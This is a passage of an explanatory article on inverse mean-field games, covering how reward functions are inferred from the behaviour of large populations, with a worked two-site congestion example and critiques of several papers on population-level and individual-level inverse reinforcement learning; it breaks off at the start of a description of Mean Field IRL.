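# Inverse mean-field games: inferring a reward function from the behaviour of a large population

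## What is a mean-field game, and what does it mean to invert one?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a population so large that no single member has a noticeable effect on the rest. Each member, or agent, acts in its own interest and responds to the distribution of the population (how many agents are in each place or condition) rather than to any particular agent. *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), covers applications including crowd motion, road traffic, epidemics, energy production and finance.

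The usual, forward problem is to calculate how a population will behave, given what its agents are trying to achieve. The inverse problem is to take records of how a population behaved and find a reward function under which that behaviour would be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by acting differently while the others carried on as before.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

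The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, such as the stretch of road a driver is on, and takes an action a, such as the next turn. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. The modeller assumes that the agent follows a policy that maximises the expected total of these numbers, often with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The reward function is part of the modeller's description of the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not store or compute any such number itself.

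For one agent in a fixed environment, the states, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process, and finding the best policy is routine if the process is small. When there is a last step, one can use backward induction, which finds the best action in every state at that step, records its value, uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the first step.

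Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward function from a record of behaviour. The literature calls this record "expert demonstrations", even when the people or programs that produced it are not experts. The inference needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, for example that the agent always takes the best action, or that it takes better actions more often than worse ones. Even then, many reward functions may fit the same record. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) cites interpretability and the ability to generalise to new environments as reasons for inferring the reward.

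### Replacing the others by a distribution

When there are many agents, each agent's rewards depend on what the others are doing. The direct approach is to describe the system by a joint state, which lists the state of every agent, but the number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even a hundred agents with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses these numbers of agents and states in two of its test problems, one on investment in product quality and the other on the spread of malware.

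The standard solution concept for such a game is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, objected that the standard way of finding one requires every agent to have full information about the states and dynamics of all the others, which becomes very complex in a large population. Their alternative uses the fact that in many large systems, such as wireless networks and road traffic, each agent has a negligible influence on any other agent, but the population as a whole has a significant influence on every agent.

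In their model the running cost of agent i is an average over the population, (1/n) Σⱼ L(zᵢ, uᵢ, zⱼ), where z is an agent's state and u its control, or action. This average stays the same if two of the other agents swap states, so agent i needs to know only how many agents are in each state. As n grows, agent i's own contribution to that distribution goes to zero, so it can treat the distribution (the "mass effect") as given when choosing its control. Physicists had long taken the same step with particles. The McKean–Vlasov equation describes one particle moving under the average influence of all the others, and this average depends on the distribution of a typical particle.

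Lasry and Lions (2007) independently arrived at the same kind of model in *Mean field games*, with examples from economics and finance. They took the name from the analogy with statistical mechanics. Each player in their model has limited information about the game and chooses a strategy based on the macroscopic information that results from everyone's actions.

Economists have studied games with a continuum of players since the 1960s. According to Laurière and colleagues, the older theory indexes every player in the continuum, whereas a mean-field game uses only one representative agent and one distribution. This simplification depends on two assumptions. Interactions must be symmetric, so that the other agents affect each agent only through their distribution, and the population must be homogeneous, so that all agents share the same transition and reward functions. Huang and colleagues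 did allow a finite number of classes of agents with different dynamics, though with a common cost function. Work on learning and inference has mostly kept to a single class, and a population whose members have different objectives needs separate treatment.

Real populations are finite, so the infinite model is an approximation. Under suitable assumptions, an equilibrium policy of the infinite game is nearly an equilibrium of the game with N agents. An agent that deviates alone can gain at most ε, which shrinks to zero as N grows. This result describes the limit, and the size of the error for a few hundred agents depends on the game.

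### Best response, equilibrium and social optimum

Write μ(s) for the share of agents in state s. This distribution over states is the mean field, and rewards and transitions may now depend on it, as r(s, a, μ) and P(s′ | s, a, μ). If every agent follows the policy π, the mean field changes from one step to the next according to the population update equation:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ)

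The equation divides the share of agents in each state according to the action probabilities, distributes each part among its next states, and adds up what arrives at s′. The sequence μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T is the mean-field flow.

Given a flow μ, a single agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because its own choices do not change the flow. Its expected total reward under a policy π is J(μ, π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ)], where γ is the discount factor. A policy that maximises J with μ held fixed is a best response to μ, and there may be several.

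A mean-field equilibrium is a pair (μ\*, π\*) that meets two conditions:

- Optimality: π\* is a best response to μ\*.
- Consistency: μ\* is the flow that results when every agent follows π\*.

A policy can be the best reply to a crowd that would not form if everyone followed that policy. In an example from the survey by Laurière and colleagues, people choose where to lay their towels on a beach with one ice cream stall. The reward at position a is −|a − a_stall| − ln ξ(a), where ξ(a) is the density of towels there. If the sand beside the stall were empty, everybody would want to be there, and it would no longer be empty. In equilibrium, all occupied positions must give the same reward, so ξ(a) is proportional to exp(−|a − a_stall|). On a beach of length one with the stall at one end, the density at the far end is then about 37% of the density at the stall.

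The two conditions also suggest an iterative way to compute an equilibrium. The method starts from a guessed flow, computes a best response to it by backward induction, runs the update equation forward to find the flow that policy produces, and repeats until the flow stops changing. Huang and colleagues already described the solution as a fixed point of two such maps applied in turn. In continuous time, the two steps become a pair of differential equations, one solved backward in time for the value of an agent's position and one solved forward for the population. In many models, called stationary, individual agents keep moving but the share in each state stays constant, so μ is a single distribution rather than a sequence.

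The social optimum, by contrast, is the pair (μ, π) that maximises J among all consistent pairs, which is what a planner who controlled every agent would choose. The planner takes into account that a change of policy changes the population's behaviour, whereas an individual agent has no reason to. In the same survey's mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates receives 3μ(C) − μ(D) and one that defects receives 4μ(C), where μ(C) and μ(D) are the shares of cooperators and defectors. Defecting always gives an agent exactly one unit more, so in equilibrium everyone defects and receives 0, although universal cooperation would give everyone 3. An observer who mistakes equilibrium behaviour for socially optimal behaviour, or the reverse, can infer the wrong reward.

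### The two-site game

The two-site game is an invented illustration, small enough to solve by hand, and no data lie behind its numbers. A large population chooses between two sites, A and B, and A loses value as it fills up. Let m be the share of agents at A. The reward of A minus the reward of B is

v − c·m

where v is the advantage of A when nobody is there and c measures how much crowding matters. In the general notation, the state is the site an agent is at, the action is the site it goes to next, and moving is free and certain to succeed. The update equation then says only that the next share at A equals the probability of choosing A.

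Choice in this game is logistic: an agent picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(v − c·m))). If A is slightly better, slightly more than half the agents choose it. This rule follows from a modified objective. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, define an entropy-regularised equilibrium, in which agents maximise their expected reward plus β times the entropy of their policy. Entropy here is the average of −log π(a | s), and is largest when all actions are equally likely. Their motive was realism. People often settle for a satisfactory choice, like a customer in a hurry who orders an acceptable dish instead of a favourite one. With β = 1 and two actions, the modified objective gives precisely the logistic rule, and the equilibrium condition becomes

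ln(m/(1−m)) = v − c·m

When v = 1.605 and c = 2, the solution is m = 0.6 to three decimal places, since 1.605 − 2 × 0.6 and ln(0.6/0.4) are both 0.405. The fixed-point loop reaches the same solution from an even split, as follows.

| Round | Share at A | Reward of A minus reward of B | Share that then chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 0.647 | 0.311 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.451 | 0.611 |
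| 4 | 0.611 | 0.383 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 0.595 | 0.416 | 0.602 |
| 6 | 0.602 | 0.400 | 0.599 |

Each round overshoots because agents react to the previous round's crowd, but the error roughly halves every time. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a general result that covers this case. Suppose the best response changes by at most c₁ times any change in the mean field, and the resulting mean field changes by at most c₂ times any change in the policy. If c₁c₂ is below 1, the loop is a contraction and converges to the only equilibrium from any starting point. In the two-site game, the combined factor is at most c/4, which is 0.5 here.

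Without randomness in the agents' choices, the loop would not converge. If every agent simply went to the better site, then from an even split all of them would choose A, A would become overcrowded, all of them would switch to B, and m would jump between 1 and 0 forever. An equilibrium would still exist at m = 0.8025, where the two sites are equally good and agents choose A with probability 0.8025, but the plain loop would not find it.

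### Existence is usual, uniqueness is not

Chen and colleagues (2021) note that a game with finitely many states and actions has at least one equilibrium if its rewards and transitions depend continuously on the mean field. The same is true of entropy-regularised equilibria. A game may have more than one equilibrium. Lasry and Lions reported unique solutions for the problems in their paper, but *On Mean Field Games in Infinite Dimension* (2024) treats it as well known that uniqueness cannot be guaranteed in general, even for finite-dimensional states.

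Mathematicians usually ensure that the equilibrium is unique by assuming a condition that Lasry and Lions introduced, now called Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Roughly, it requires that a state not become more attractive relative to the rest when more of the population moves there. According to *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022), it has been the most popular criterion for uniqueness in the mathematical literature. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper proposes two further conditions that could also guarantee uniqueness.

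The two-site game satisfies the condition whenever c is positive. As m goes from 0 to 1, the left side of the equilibrium equation rises from minus to plus infinity while the right side falls, so they cross exactly once. This argument fails if c is negative, meaning that agents prefer company. With v = −3 and c = −6, for example, there are three equilibria, at m ≈ 0.07, m = 0.5 and m ≈ 0.93. The loop converges to the lowest from any start below 0.5 and to the highest from any start above 0.5. The same reward function is therefore compatible with site A being almost empty or almost full, and knowing the reward exactly is not enough to predict which will happen.

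A unique equilibrium does not ensure that the loop converges, either. With v = 3 and c = 6, the only equilibrium is m = 0.5, but the loop oscillates forever from any other starting point because agents overreact to the previous round.

Adding more entropy helps with both problems. In the two-site game, a weight β divides both v and c, so a large enough β always brings the factor c/(4β) below 1. More generally, Chen and colleagues (2021) state that the loop converges to a unique equilibrium if β is large relative to the scale of the rewards. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Where its contraction condition holds, the equilibrium mean field is unique and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. However, agents with a large β respond only weakly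 to rewards, which may be a poor description of the population.

### The inverse problem and its data

Inverting a mean-field game means finding a reward function r(s, a, μ) under which the observed pair (μᴱ, πᴱ) is an equilibrium. The superscript E stands for "expert". The observer knows the states and actions, and may also know the transition function or have a simulator instead. Only the optimality condition of the equilibrium constrains the reward, because the other condition, that μᴱ is consistent with πᴱ, depends on the transitions and not on the reward. The observer therefore needs a reward that makes πᴱ a best response to the observed population μᴱ.

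*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) places this task within inverse game theory, the search for rewards that would make the observed play rational. It notes that economists and optimisation researchers have long worked on the same question under names such as model estimation and inverse optimisation. For mean-field games, the work goes back at least to *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017), in which Yang, Ye and colleagues learned both a reward function and the population's dynamics from real data. They reported the first empirical test of a mean-field game model on a social media population.

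The unknown can be a few numbers rather than a whole function. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level in Mixed-Individual Mean Field Games*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) fix the form of the model and recover two hidden quantities from noisy observations: the cost of labour to an individual, and a degree of altruism that places the population between selfish equilibrium and full cooperation.

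What an observer can infer depends heavily on what the observer can see. The literature works with four kinds of data.

**Trajectories of individual agents.** The record for each sampled agent is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T of states and actions. Chen and colleagues (2022) and Alkır and colleagues both start from such sequences. The observer can estimate the mean field μₜ(s) as the fraction of sampled agents in state s at time t, so it doesn't need to be measured separately. Some formulations need only individual state–action pairs sampled from the equilibrium, not complete sequences.

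**Population flows with policies.** Here one observation is a sequence μ₀, π₀, μ₁, π₁, … for the entire population. Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the approach of Yang and colleagues this way and contrast it with their own. One run of a game with 100 agents yields 100 individual trajectories but only one population flow, so population flows accumulate more slowly. To know πₜ(a | s), the observer also has to know what fraction of the agents in each state took each action. Chen and colleagues obtained those fractions in their experiments by averaging over the individual trajectories.

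With **densities alone**, the observer knows how many agents were in each state at each time, but not who moved where. An example is a count of people in different parts of a station over time.

A value function gives the best expected total reward an agent can obtain from each state onwards. Mathematicians who study the differential equations of mean-field games often ask what they could recover from measurements of this function, for instance at the starting time and for many different initial populations. In an application, this would mean knowing what agents stand to gain or lose, which their movements do not directly show.

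Most methods called "mean-field inverse reinforcement learning" need trajectories of individual agents, though the name can give the impression that a description of the whole population is enough. In the two-site game, for example, the number of agents at each site doesn't determine how many move between sites. Suppose the share at A is 0.6 in every period. If agents choose afresh each time, as the model assumes, 24% of the population moves from A to B between one period and the next, and another 24% moves from B to A. The counts would be identical if every agent stayed forever at the site where it began.

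## Can the population be treated as one decision-maker?

In a mean-field game, every agent solves its own decision problem. Yang and colleagues replaced these problems with a single one for the whole population. If the population behaves like one agent, an observer can apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to it, regardless of its size.

### From many agents to one

The single decision-maker in this reduction is an imaginary controller who moves the whole population. Its Markov decision process has four parts:

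- State: the mean field μₜ.
- Action: the policy πₜ that all agents follow at that step.
- Reward: the societal reward r̄(μ, π) = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a, μ), which is the average of the individual rewards.
- Transition: the population update equation, which involves no chance once the policy is fixed.

In Yang and colleagues' version, the states are topics that people post about on social media. The action is a matrix P, whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that someone in topic i moves to topic j at the next step.

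Their central theorem links the mean-field game to this process through the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Let Vₙ(i) be the value to an individual of being in topic i at step n, and let V\*(μₙ) = Σᵢ μₙ(i) Vₙ(i) be the average of these values over the population. The proof arrives at

V\*(μₙ) = max over P of { r̄(μₙ, P) + Σⱼ μₙ₊₁(j) Vₙ₊₁(j) }

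and then replaces the last sum with V\*(μₙ₊₁), which gives the Bellman equation of the controller.

This replacement changes the problem. In the displayed line, the numbers Vₙ₊₁(j) are constants, because an individual takes the future value of each topic as given. When V\*(μₙ₊₁) replaces them, a change in P changes μₙ₊₁ and therefore the values, since the reward in a topic depends on how many people are there. Unlike an individual, the controller takes this effect into account, so their choices are sure to coincide only if the values do not depend on how people are distributed across topics.

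The two-site game shows how much this can matter. Until now we have needed only the difference between the two rewards, but the average reward depends on both, so from here on B is worth 0 and A is worth v − c·m. With v = 1.605, c = 2 and no randomness in the agents' choices, the equilibrium is m = 0.8025, as before, and every agent receives 0. The controller maximises the average reward, m(v − c·m), by choosing m = v/(2c), or about 0.40, which gives an average of 0.32.

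### The experiment on Twitter

Yang and colleagues applied the reduction to the activity of 406 Twitter users over 27 days. Each day gave one trajectory of 16 hourly steps, from 9 a.m. to midnight, over 15 topics. Because the topics changed from day to day, they numbered them by popularity at the start of each day, with topic 0 the most popular.

In this model, the probability of a day's trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward, and a neural network represents the reward function. Each round of fitting samples artificial days from the current policy, adjusts the network so that the real days score higher relative to the artificial ones, and then improves the policy under the new reward. The procedure adapts Guided Cost Learning, which infers the reward of a single agent.

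In the test, the model received only the initial distribution for each of six held-out days and predicted the distributions for the rest of the day. The two baselines were a vector autoregression, which predicts each hour as a linear function of earlier hours, and a recurrent neural network. The errors below are Jensen–Shannon divergences between the predicted and measured distributions, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

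| Method | Error at the end of the day | Average error over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field game | 0.0029 | 0.0049 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.0070 | 0.0081 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The mean-field model's error was 58% smaller than the autoregression's at the end of the day and 40% smaller on average. But neither baseline was strong. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 (or 1, with base-2 logarithms), so the neural network had more or less failed. The autoregression used 18 lags of 15 topics, which in the standard form means estimating 270 coefficients for each topic, and the 21 training days supplied only 336 hourly observations. The researchers did not report comparing the model with a simpler forecast, such as the average training day.

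They also emphasised that their model needed only the initial distribution of each training day, while the baselines used every hour. That is true of the step that improves the policy, but the reward this step maximises came from complete days of data.

To interpret the fitted reward, Yang and colleagues evaluated it on nine combinations of a population distribution and an action. The reward was highest when people were concentrated in the topics that were popular at the start of the day and were moving towards the more crowded ones. It was lowest when people were spread evenly. Agents who maximise this reward therefore follow the crowd.

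Part of this result comes from the form of the policy. Yang and colleagues drew each row of P from a distribution whose weights are ln(1 + exp(θ(μⱼ − μᵢ))), where θ is a parameter. When θ is positive, people tend to move to more crowded topics, whatever the reward function. They acknowledged that this choice introduced bias and caused noticeable differences between the real and the generated transition matrices. They also wrote that the connection between such a reward and any optimisation by the population needs more empirical study.

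### Selfish agents mistaken for cooperative ones

Chen and colleagues (2022) objected that the reduction solves a different problem from the mean-field game. A controller that maximises total societal reward finds the social optimum, which need not be an equilibrium. If the data come from self-interested agents, the method searches for a reward function under which their equilibrium would have been best for the population. It may well find one, but that function will usually differ from the agents' actual reward function.

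In the two-site game with logistic choice, the controller maximises the average reward plus the entropy of the policy:

m(v − c·m) + H(m), where H(m) = −m ln m − (1−m) ln(1−m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(m/(1−m)) = v − 2c·m

The condition for the optimum has 2c·m on the right, while the equilibrium condition has c·m. The extra c·m is the loss that one more agent at A causes to the agents already there, which a selfish agent ignores. With v = 1.605 and c = 2, the equilibrium is m = 0.60 and the optimum is about m = 0.45.

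Suppose an observer knows v, sees m = 0.6, and wants to infer c. The left side of both equations is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

- If the agents are selfish, 0.405 = 1.605 − 0.6c, so c = 2.
- If they cooperate, 0.405 = 1.605 − 1.2c, so c = 1.

Both interpretations fit perfectly. Observing the same population under other known values of v would not distinguish them, because both predict the share m that solves ln(m/(1−m)) = v − 2m.

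The two explanations lead to different advice. If c = 1 and the agents cooperate, the population is already at its optimum and nothing needs correcting. If c = 2 and they are selfish, reducing the share using A from 0.60 to 0.45 would raise the average reward plus entropy from 0.92 to 1.01. A charge of 0.90 for using A, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone, would produce this shift.

Chen and colleagues tested their objection on five simulated games. They generated the data from an equilibrium in three games (investment in product quality, malware spread and rock-paper-scissors) and from a social optimum in the other two (virus infection and a left-right choice). They then compared the population-level method with their own, which infers an individual reward from individual trajectories. Both methods came close to the true behaviour in the social-optimum games, but the population-level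 method had larger errors in the equilibrium games. The same pattern appeared when they changed the transition function and recomputed the behaviour from the inferred rewards.

The scoring explains much of this difference. Chen and colleagues judged an inferred reward by comparing its social optimum with that of the true reward. The population-level method looks for a reward whose optimum is the observed behaviour, so even a perfect fit to equilibrium data scores badly whenever the equilibrium is not optimal. In the two-site game, it would infer c = 1, which gives an optimum of 0.60 when the true optimum is 0.45. The experiment therefore confirms that the misreading occurs in these games, but it does not show that the population-level method is worse at predicting the behaviour observed in them.

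In a side remark in the same paper, Chen and colleagues wrongly describe the social optimum as the equilibrium with the highest expected reward, and conclude that if there is only one equilibrium, it is also the social optimum. The two-site game is a counterexample. Its only equilibrium has 60% of agents at A, and its social optimum has 45%. The optimum is not an equilibrium, because when 45% of agents are at A, A is worth 0.70 more than B, and 67% of agents would choose it. Randomness in the agents' choices doesn't cause this gap, since without it the equilibrium has 80% at A and the optimum has 40%. The mean-field prisoner's dilemma, where everyone defects in equilibrium, is another counterexample.

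The mistake makes their objection look weaker than it is. The reduction can infer the wrong reward for selfish agents even when there is exactly one equilibrium. They write that it fails if agents do not fully cooperate or if the equilibrium may not be unique, which could suggest that a unique equilibrium is enough for it to work.

### When one objective does describe selfish agents

Selfish behaviour can nevertheless maximise a single function, provided that the function is not the average reward. In the two-site game, consider

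F(m) = v·m − c·m²/2 + H(m)

The derivative of F is zero when ln(m/(1−m)) = v − c·m, which is the equilibrium condition. The population therefore behaves as if a controller were maximising F, although no agent has F as its objective. F is the societal objective with the crowding term halved.

Game theorists call such a function a potential, and a game that has one a potential game. More generally, let d(s, a) be the share of the population that is in state s and takes action a, and let rewards depend on d. The game has a potential if the derivative of some function F(d) with respect to each d(s, a) is the individual reward r(s, a, d). For smooth rewards, this is possible only if effects between sites are symmetric, so that an additional agent at site x affects the reward at site y as much as an additional agent at y affects the reward at x. Simple congestion meets this condition because a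 crowd at one site does not change the reward at any other. Rock-paper-scissors violates it, since more players of rock make paper more rewarding, but more players of paper make rock less rewarding.

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the reduction holds only for fully cooperative agents is therefore correct only for a controller that maximises the societal reward. In a potential game, a different controller reproduces the behaviour of selfish agents, so an observer can still model them as one decision-maker by interpreting the fitted function as a potential rather than an average reward. Suppose the observer fits v·m − k·m² plus entropy to the share of 0.6 and finds k = 1. Then c is 1 if the function is an average reward and 2 if it is a potential. Both interpretations give the same forecasts, so a population-level model can predict well even if its fitted function is not the population's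 average reward.

The function F can also describe a single agent. In concave-utility reinforcement learning, an agent maximises a concave function F of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for each visit. Such an agent might explore as widely as possible, avoid risk, or stay close to an old habit. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* builds on a theorem by Geist and colleagues, which shows that the solutions to any such problem are exactly the equilibria of a mean-field game with the reward r(s, a, d) = ∂F/∂d(s, a).

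In the two-site game, the single agent could be a person who spends a fraction m of the time at A and enjoys it less the more often they go. With the same v and c, this person spends 60% of the time at A, which matches the 60% of the selfish population found there. An observer who sees only these frequencies cannot tell whether boredom or crowding produced them. The theorem covers only games whose reward is the gradient of a concave function, so it does not show that every population can be treated as one agent.

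The equivalence matters for inference because ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can exclude the true reward of such an agent. The paper gives the example of a ship's captain who can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1, past dangerous waters worth −100. The direct route to the best port is optimal for anyone who steers perfectly. This captain knows they make mistakes under mental strain, so they take a more forgiving route to the second-best port. Any reward function that makes this route optimal in the ordinary sense differs from the captain's own, however much data is available.

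The proposed remedy is to define the admissible rewards by the equilibrium condition of the equivalent game. Let dᴱ be the observed frequencies. A reward function is admissible if

max over d of Σ d(s, a) r(s, a, dᴱ) − Σ dᴱ(s, a) r(s, a, dᴱ) = 0

where both sums run over all states and actions. The left side is the exploitability, meaning the most that an individual could gain by deviating while the population stays at dᴱ. The condition is both necessary and sufficient. If the exploitability is convex in the parameters of the reward and the reward is smooth, an existing algorithm brings it below ε in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². These results are theoretical, with no experiment to support them, and they assume that the transition function is known. They also give no guarantee that a close estimate of the policy from a finite sample leads to a similar set of rewards.

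### Inferring the degree of altruism

Agents may also be only partly cooperative. In the two-site game, let w be the weight an agent gives to the loss it causes others, with w = 0 for a selfish agent and w = 1 for a fully cooperative one. The condition becomes ln(m/(1−m)) = v − (1 + w)c·m, and a share of 0.6 implies only that (1 + w)c = 2. To find w, the observer must already know c.

Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, infer such a weight in continuous time. Their motivating case is a shared resource that people may exhaust, as in overfishing. An agent's state X is its wealth from exploiting the resource, and α is its effort. The state follows

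dX = (b_α α + b_x X) dt + σ dW

where W is random noise. Each agent minimises the expected value of

½ ∫ [ c_α α² + c_x X² + c_μ (λ·x̄ + (1−λ)·E[X])² ] dt

over a period from 0 to T. The first term is the cost of labour, and the other two are regulatory costs. In the last term, x̄ is the average state of the population, which the agent takes as given, and E[X] is the average that would result if everyone followed the agent's own policy. The two are equal in equilibrium, but only E[X] changes when the agent considers a different policy. The altruism level is 1 − λ, which is 0 for a purely selfish agent and 1 for a fully cooperative one.

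A regulator sets c_x and c_μ and knows how effort affects wealth. The two unknowns are the labour cost c_α and the altruism level.

In equilibrium, effort is a linear function of the agent's state:

α = −(b_α/c_α)(2rₜX + qₜ)

The function rₜ depends on the labour cost and on c_x, but not on altruism. The function qₜ is zero at time T and satisfies

−dq/dt = −(2b_α²/c_α) r q + b_x q + c_μ(1−λ) x̄

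Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi prove that an observer who knows this linear strategy exactly can identify both the labour cost and the altruism level. The slope at any one time before T determines the labour cost, because the equation that links them has only one root. Once the labour cost is known, the intercept determines the altruism level. They note that inverse reinforcement learning usually does not give a unique answer, and that their result probably depends on the structure they assumed.

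The interaction weight c_μ affects effort only through the product c_μ(1−λ) in the equation for qₜ. It appears by itself only in a third function, which does not affect effort. A population with c_μ = 1 and altruism 0.1 therefore behaves exactly like one with c_μ = 0.5 and altruism 0.2, or like a fully altruistic one with c_μ = 0.1. The formula for the altruism level divides by c_μ, so a regulator who assumes half the true c_μ will infer twice the true altruism.

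Treating c_μ as known is reasonable if the regulator sets it as a charge and agents weigh that charge at face value. If agents also care about the resource for its own sake, c_μ is uncertain and their behaviour reveals only the product.

Even the conclusion that agents have some altruism depends on the form of the cost. In this model, a purely selfish agent ignores the interaction term because it cannot change x̄, so any non-zero intercept counts as evidence of altruism. But selfish agents might also have a private cost κ·x̄·X, for example because holding on to wealth from the resource is more expensive when everyone has taken a lot. If κ = c_μ(1−λ), their effort would satisfy the same equations, and a regulator who left this cost out of the model would mistake it for concern for others.

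The paper's simulation had 100 agents, 1,000 time steps, a true labour cost of 1, a true altruism level of 0.1, and c_μ = 1. The procedure regressed the agents' actions on their states at each time step to obtain the slope and intercept, then applied the theorem's formulas. It recovered the labour cost with an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The altruism estimate was also accurate, and its uncertainty shrank as the number of simulated rounds rose from 1 to 50.

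The error is extremely small because the simulated actions were exact linear functions of the states, so the regression had no noise. Random variation entered the altruism estimate only through the population average. The simulation confirms that the formulas and the code are consistent, but it does not test what happens if people choose their effort imprecisely or if the cost function has a different form.

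### Populations assumed to cooperate

Cooperation may be a reasonable assumption from the start for some populations, such as a fleet of machines under common management. Cao, Li and Wang (2026) developed a method for this case in *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*. They describe inverse reinforcement learning for social optima as unexplored, although Chen and colleagues interpret Yang and colleagues' method as already doing this.

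Their setting is linear-quadratic, which means that states change linearly and costs are quadratic. An agent with state x and action u has the running cost

(x − Γx̄)ᵀ Q (x − Γx̄) + uᵀ R u

where x̄ is the population average, Γ determines how an agent's target depends on that average, and Q and R are matrices of weights. The weights may be negative in some directions, so that a deviation lowers the cost. The population minimises the sum of all these costs. The optimal action is u = −Kx − K̄x̄, where the matrix K gives the response to the agent's own state and K̄ the response to the average.

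The method first estimates K and K̄ from observed trajectories by least squares. It then fixes R and runs two loops in sequence. The first loop adjusts Q until the optimal response to an agent's own state matches K, and the second adjusts a separate weight on the population average until the other response matches K̄. Cao, Li and Wang prove that both loops converge from suitable starting values. A second version of the algorithm uses additional trajectory data instead of knowledge of the dynamics.

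In a simulation with 40 agents, the version that is given the dynamics reproduced K and K̄ with an error of 0.0011 each, and the version that is not had errors of 0.0070 and 0.0029. The method can therefore imitate the population closely. This does not show that it recovers the population's cost function, because a theorem in the paper describes a family of weights with the same optimal responses.

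The simulation example shows how different these weights can be. An agent's state has two components, R = 1, and the true Q has −1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without the small noise terms that depend on the state and the action, a Q with 1 and 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere gives exactly the same K, with the weight on the population average unchanged. The population behaves the same way under both sets of weights, but when the second component is zero, a larger first component lowers the cost under the true weights and raises it under the alternative ones.

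The paper's numerical demonstration of non-uniqueness is less convincing. In a second example, the algorithm returns a response of 8.45 to the first component of the state, along with the matrix P that should produce it. Substituting that matrix into the paper's formula for K gives about 0.04. The reported matrices therefore do not produce the reported behaviour, so only the theorem supports the claim of non-uniqueness.

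The assumption of cooperation affects the result here as it does in the two-site game. In a one-dimensional version without the noise terms that depend on state and action, each agent has the cost q(x − γx̄)² plus a cost of acting. The agents' response to the population average depends on q(2γ − γ²) if they cooperate and on qγ if they are selfish. If the value inferred from the data is 0.75q, a cooperative population has γ = 0.5, so each agent's target is half the population average. A selfish population with the same behaviour has γ = 0.75, so the target is three quarters of the average.

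## How is a reward inferred from the trajectories of individual agents?

One way to infer a reward from individual trajectories is to look for a reward function that makes each agent's recorded choices a good response to the crowd around it. Treating the population as one decision-maker instead can give the wrong individual reward when its members are selfish.

Chen and colleagues developed two methods of this kind. Mean Field IRL (inverse reinforcement learning) assumes that agents always act optimally. Mean-Field Adversarial IRL allows for mistakes and was designed to improve on Mean Field IRL, although its first version dates from 2021 and the Mean Field IRL paper was published in 2022. Methods from 2025 and 2026 build on this work but use convex and kernel formulations instead of neural networks.

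### Fixing the mean field at its observed value

In principle, testing a candidate reward function takes a lot of computation. One would have to run the loop of best responses and population updates to find the equilibrium that the candidate implies, then compare that equilibrium with the data. The loop may not converge, there may be several equilibria, and the whole calculation has to be repeated for each new candidate.

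Both methods avoid this by using a mean field μ̂ₜ estimated from the recorded state frequencies, instead of the one that the candidate reward would produce. This is justified if the data come from an equilibrium, because the agents were then responding to the same mean field that μ̂ₜ estimates. With μ̂ₜ fixed, the reward r(s, a, μ̂ₜ) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, μ̂ₜ) can still change over time, but they no longer depend on anyone's policy. The problem is then to infer the reward of a single agent in a given environment, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

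In the two-site game, an observer who knows that v = 1.605 and counts 60% of agents at A can find c without computing an equilibrium. Solving ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.605 − 0.6c gives c = 2.

One drawback of the substitution is that errors in the estimated mean field carry over to the reward. If 100 agents each choose once, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.05, which produces a standard error of about 0.5 in c. Fifty independent rounds would reduce the error in c to about 0.07.

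The other drawback is that the observer sees how agents respond only to the crowds that occurred. If v is also unknown, a constant share of 0.6 determines only the difference v − 0.6c = 0.405. A reward with v = 0.405 and no crowding effect fits equally well but gives different forecasts. If a subsidy added 1 to the value of A, the share there would rise to 0.75 under the true reward and to 0.80 under the reward without crowding. A mean field that changes during the recorded period gives the observer more information for separating v from c.

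### Mean Field IRL

In Mean Field IRL the candidate reward r_ω is a function with adjustable parameters ω, in practice a neural network whose inputs are the state, the action and the mean field. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the mean field μ̂ from the recorded trajectories.
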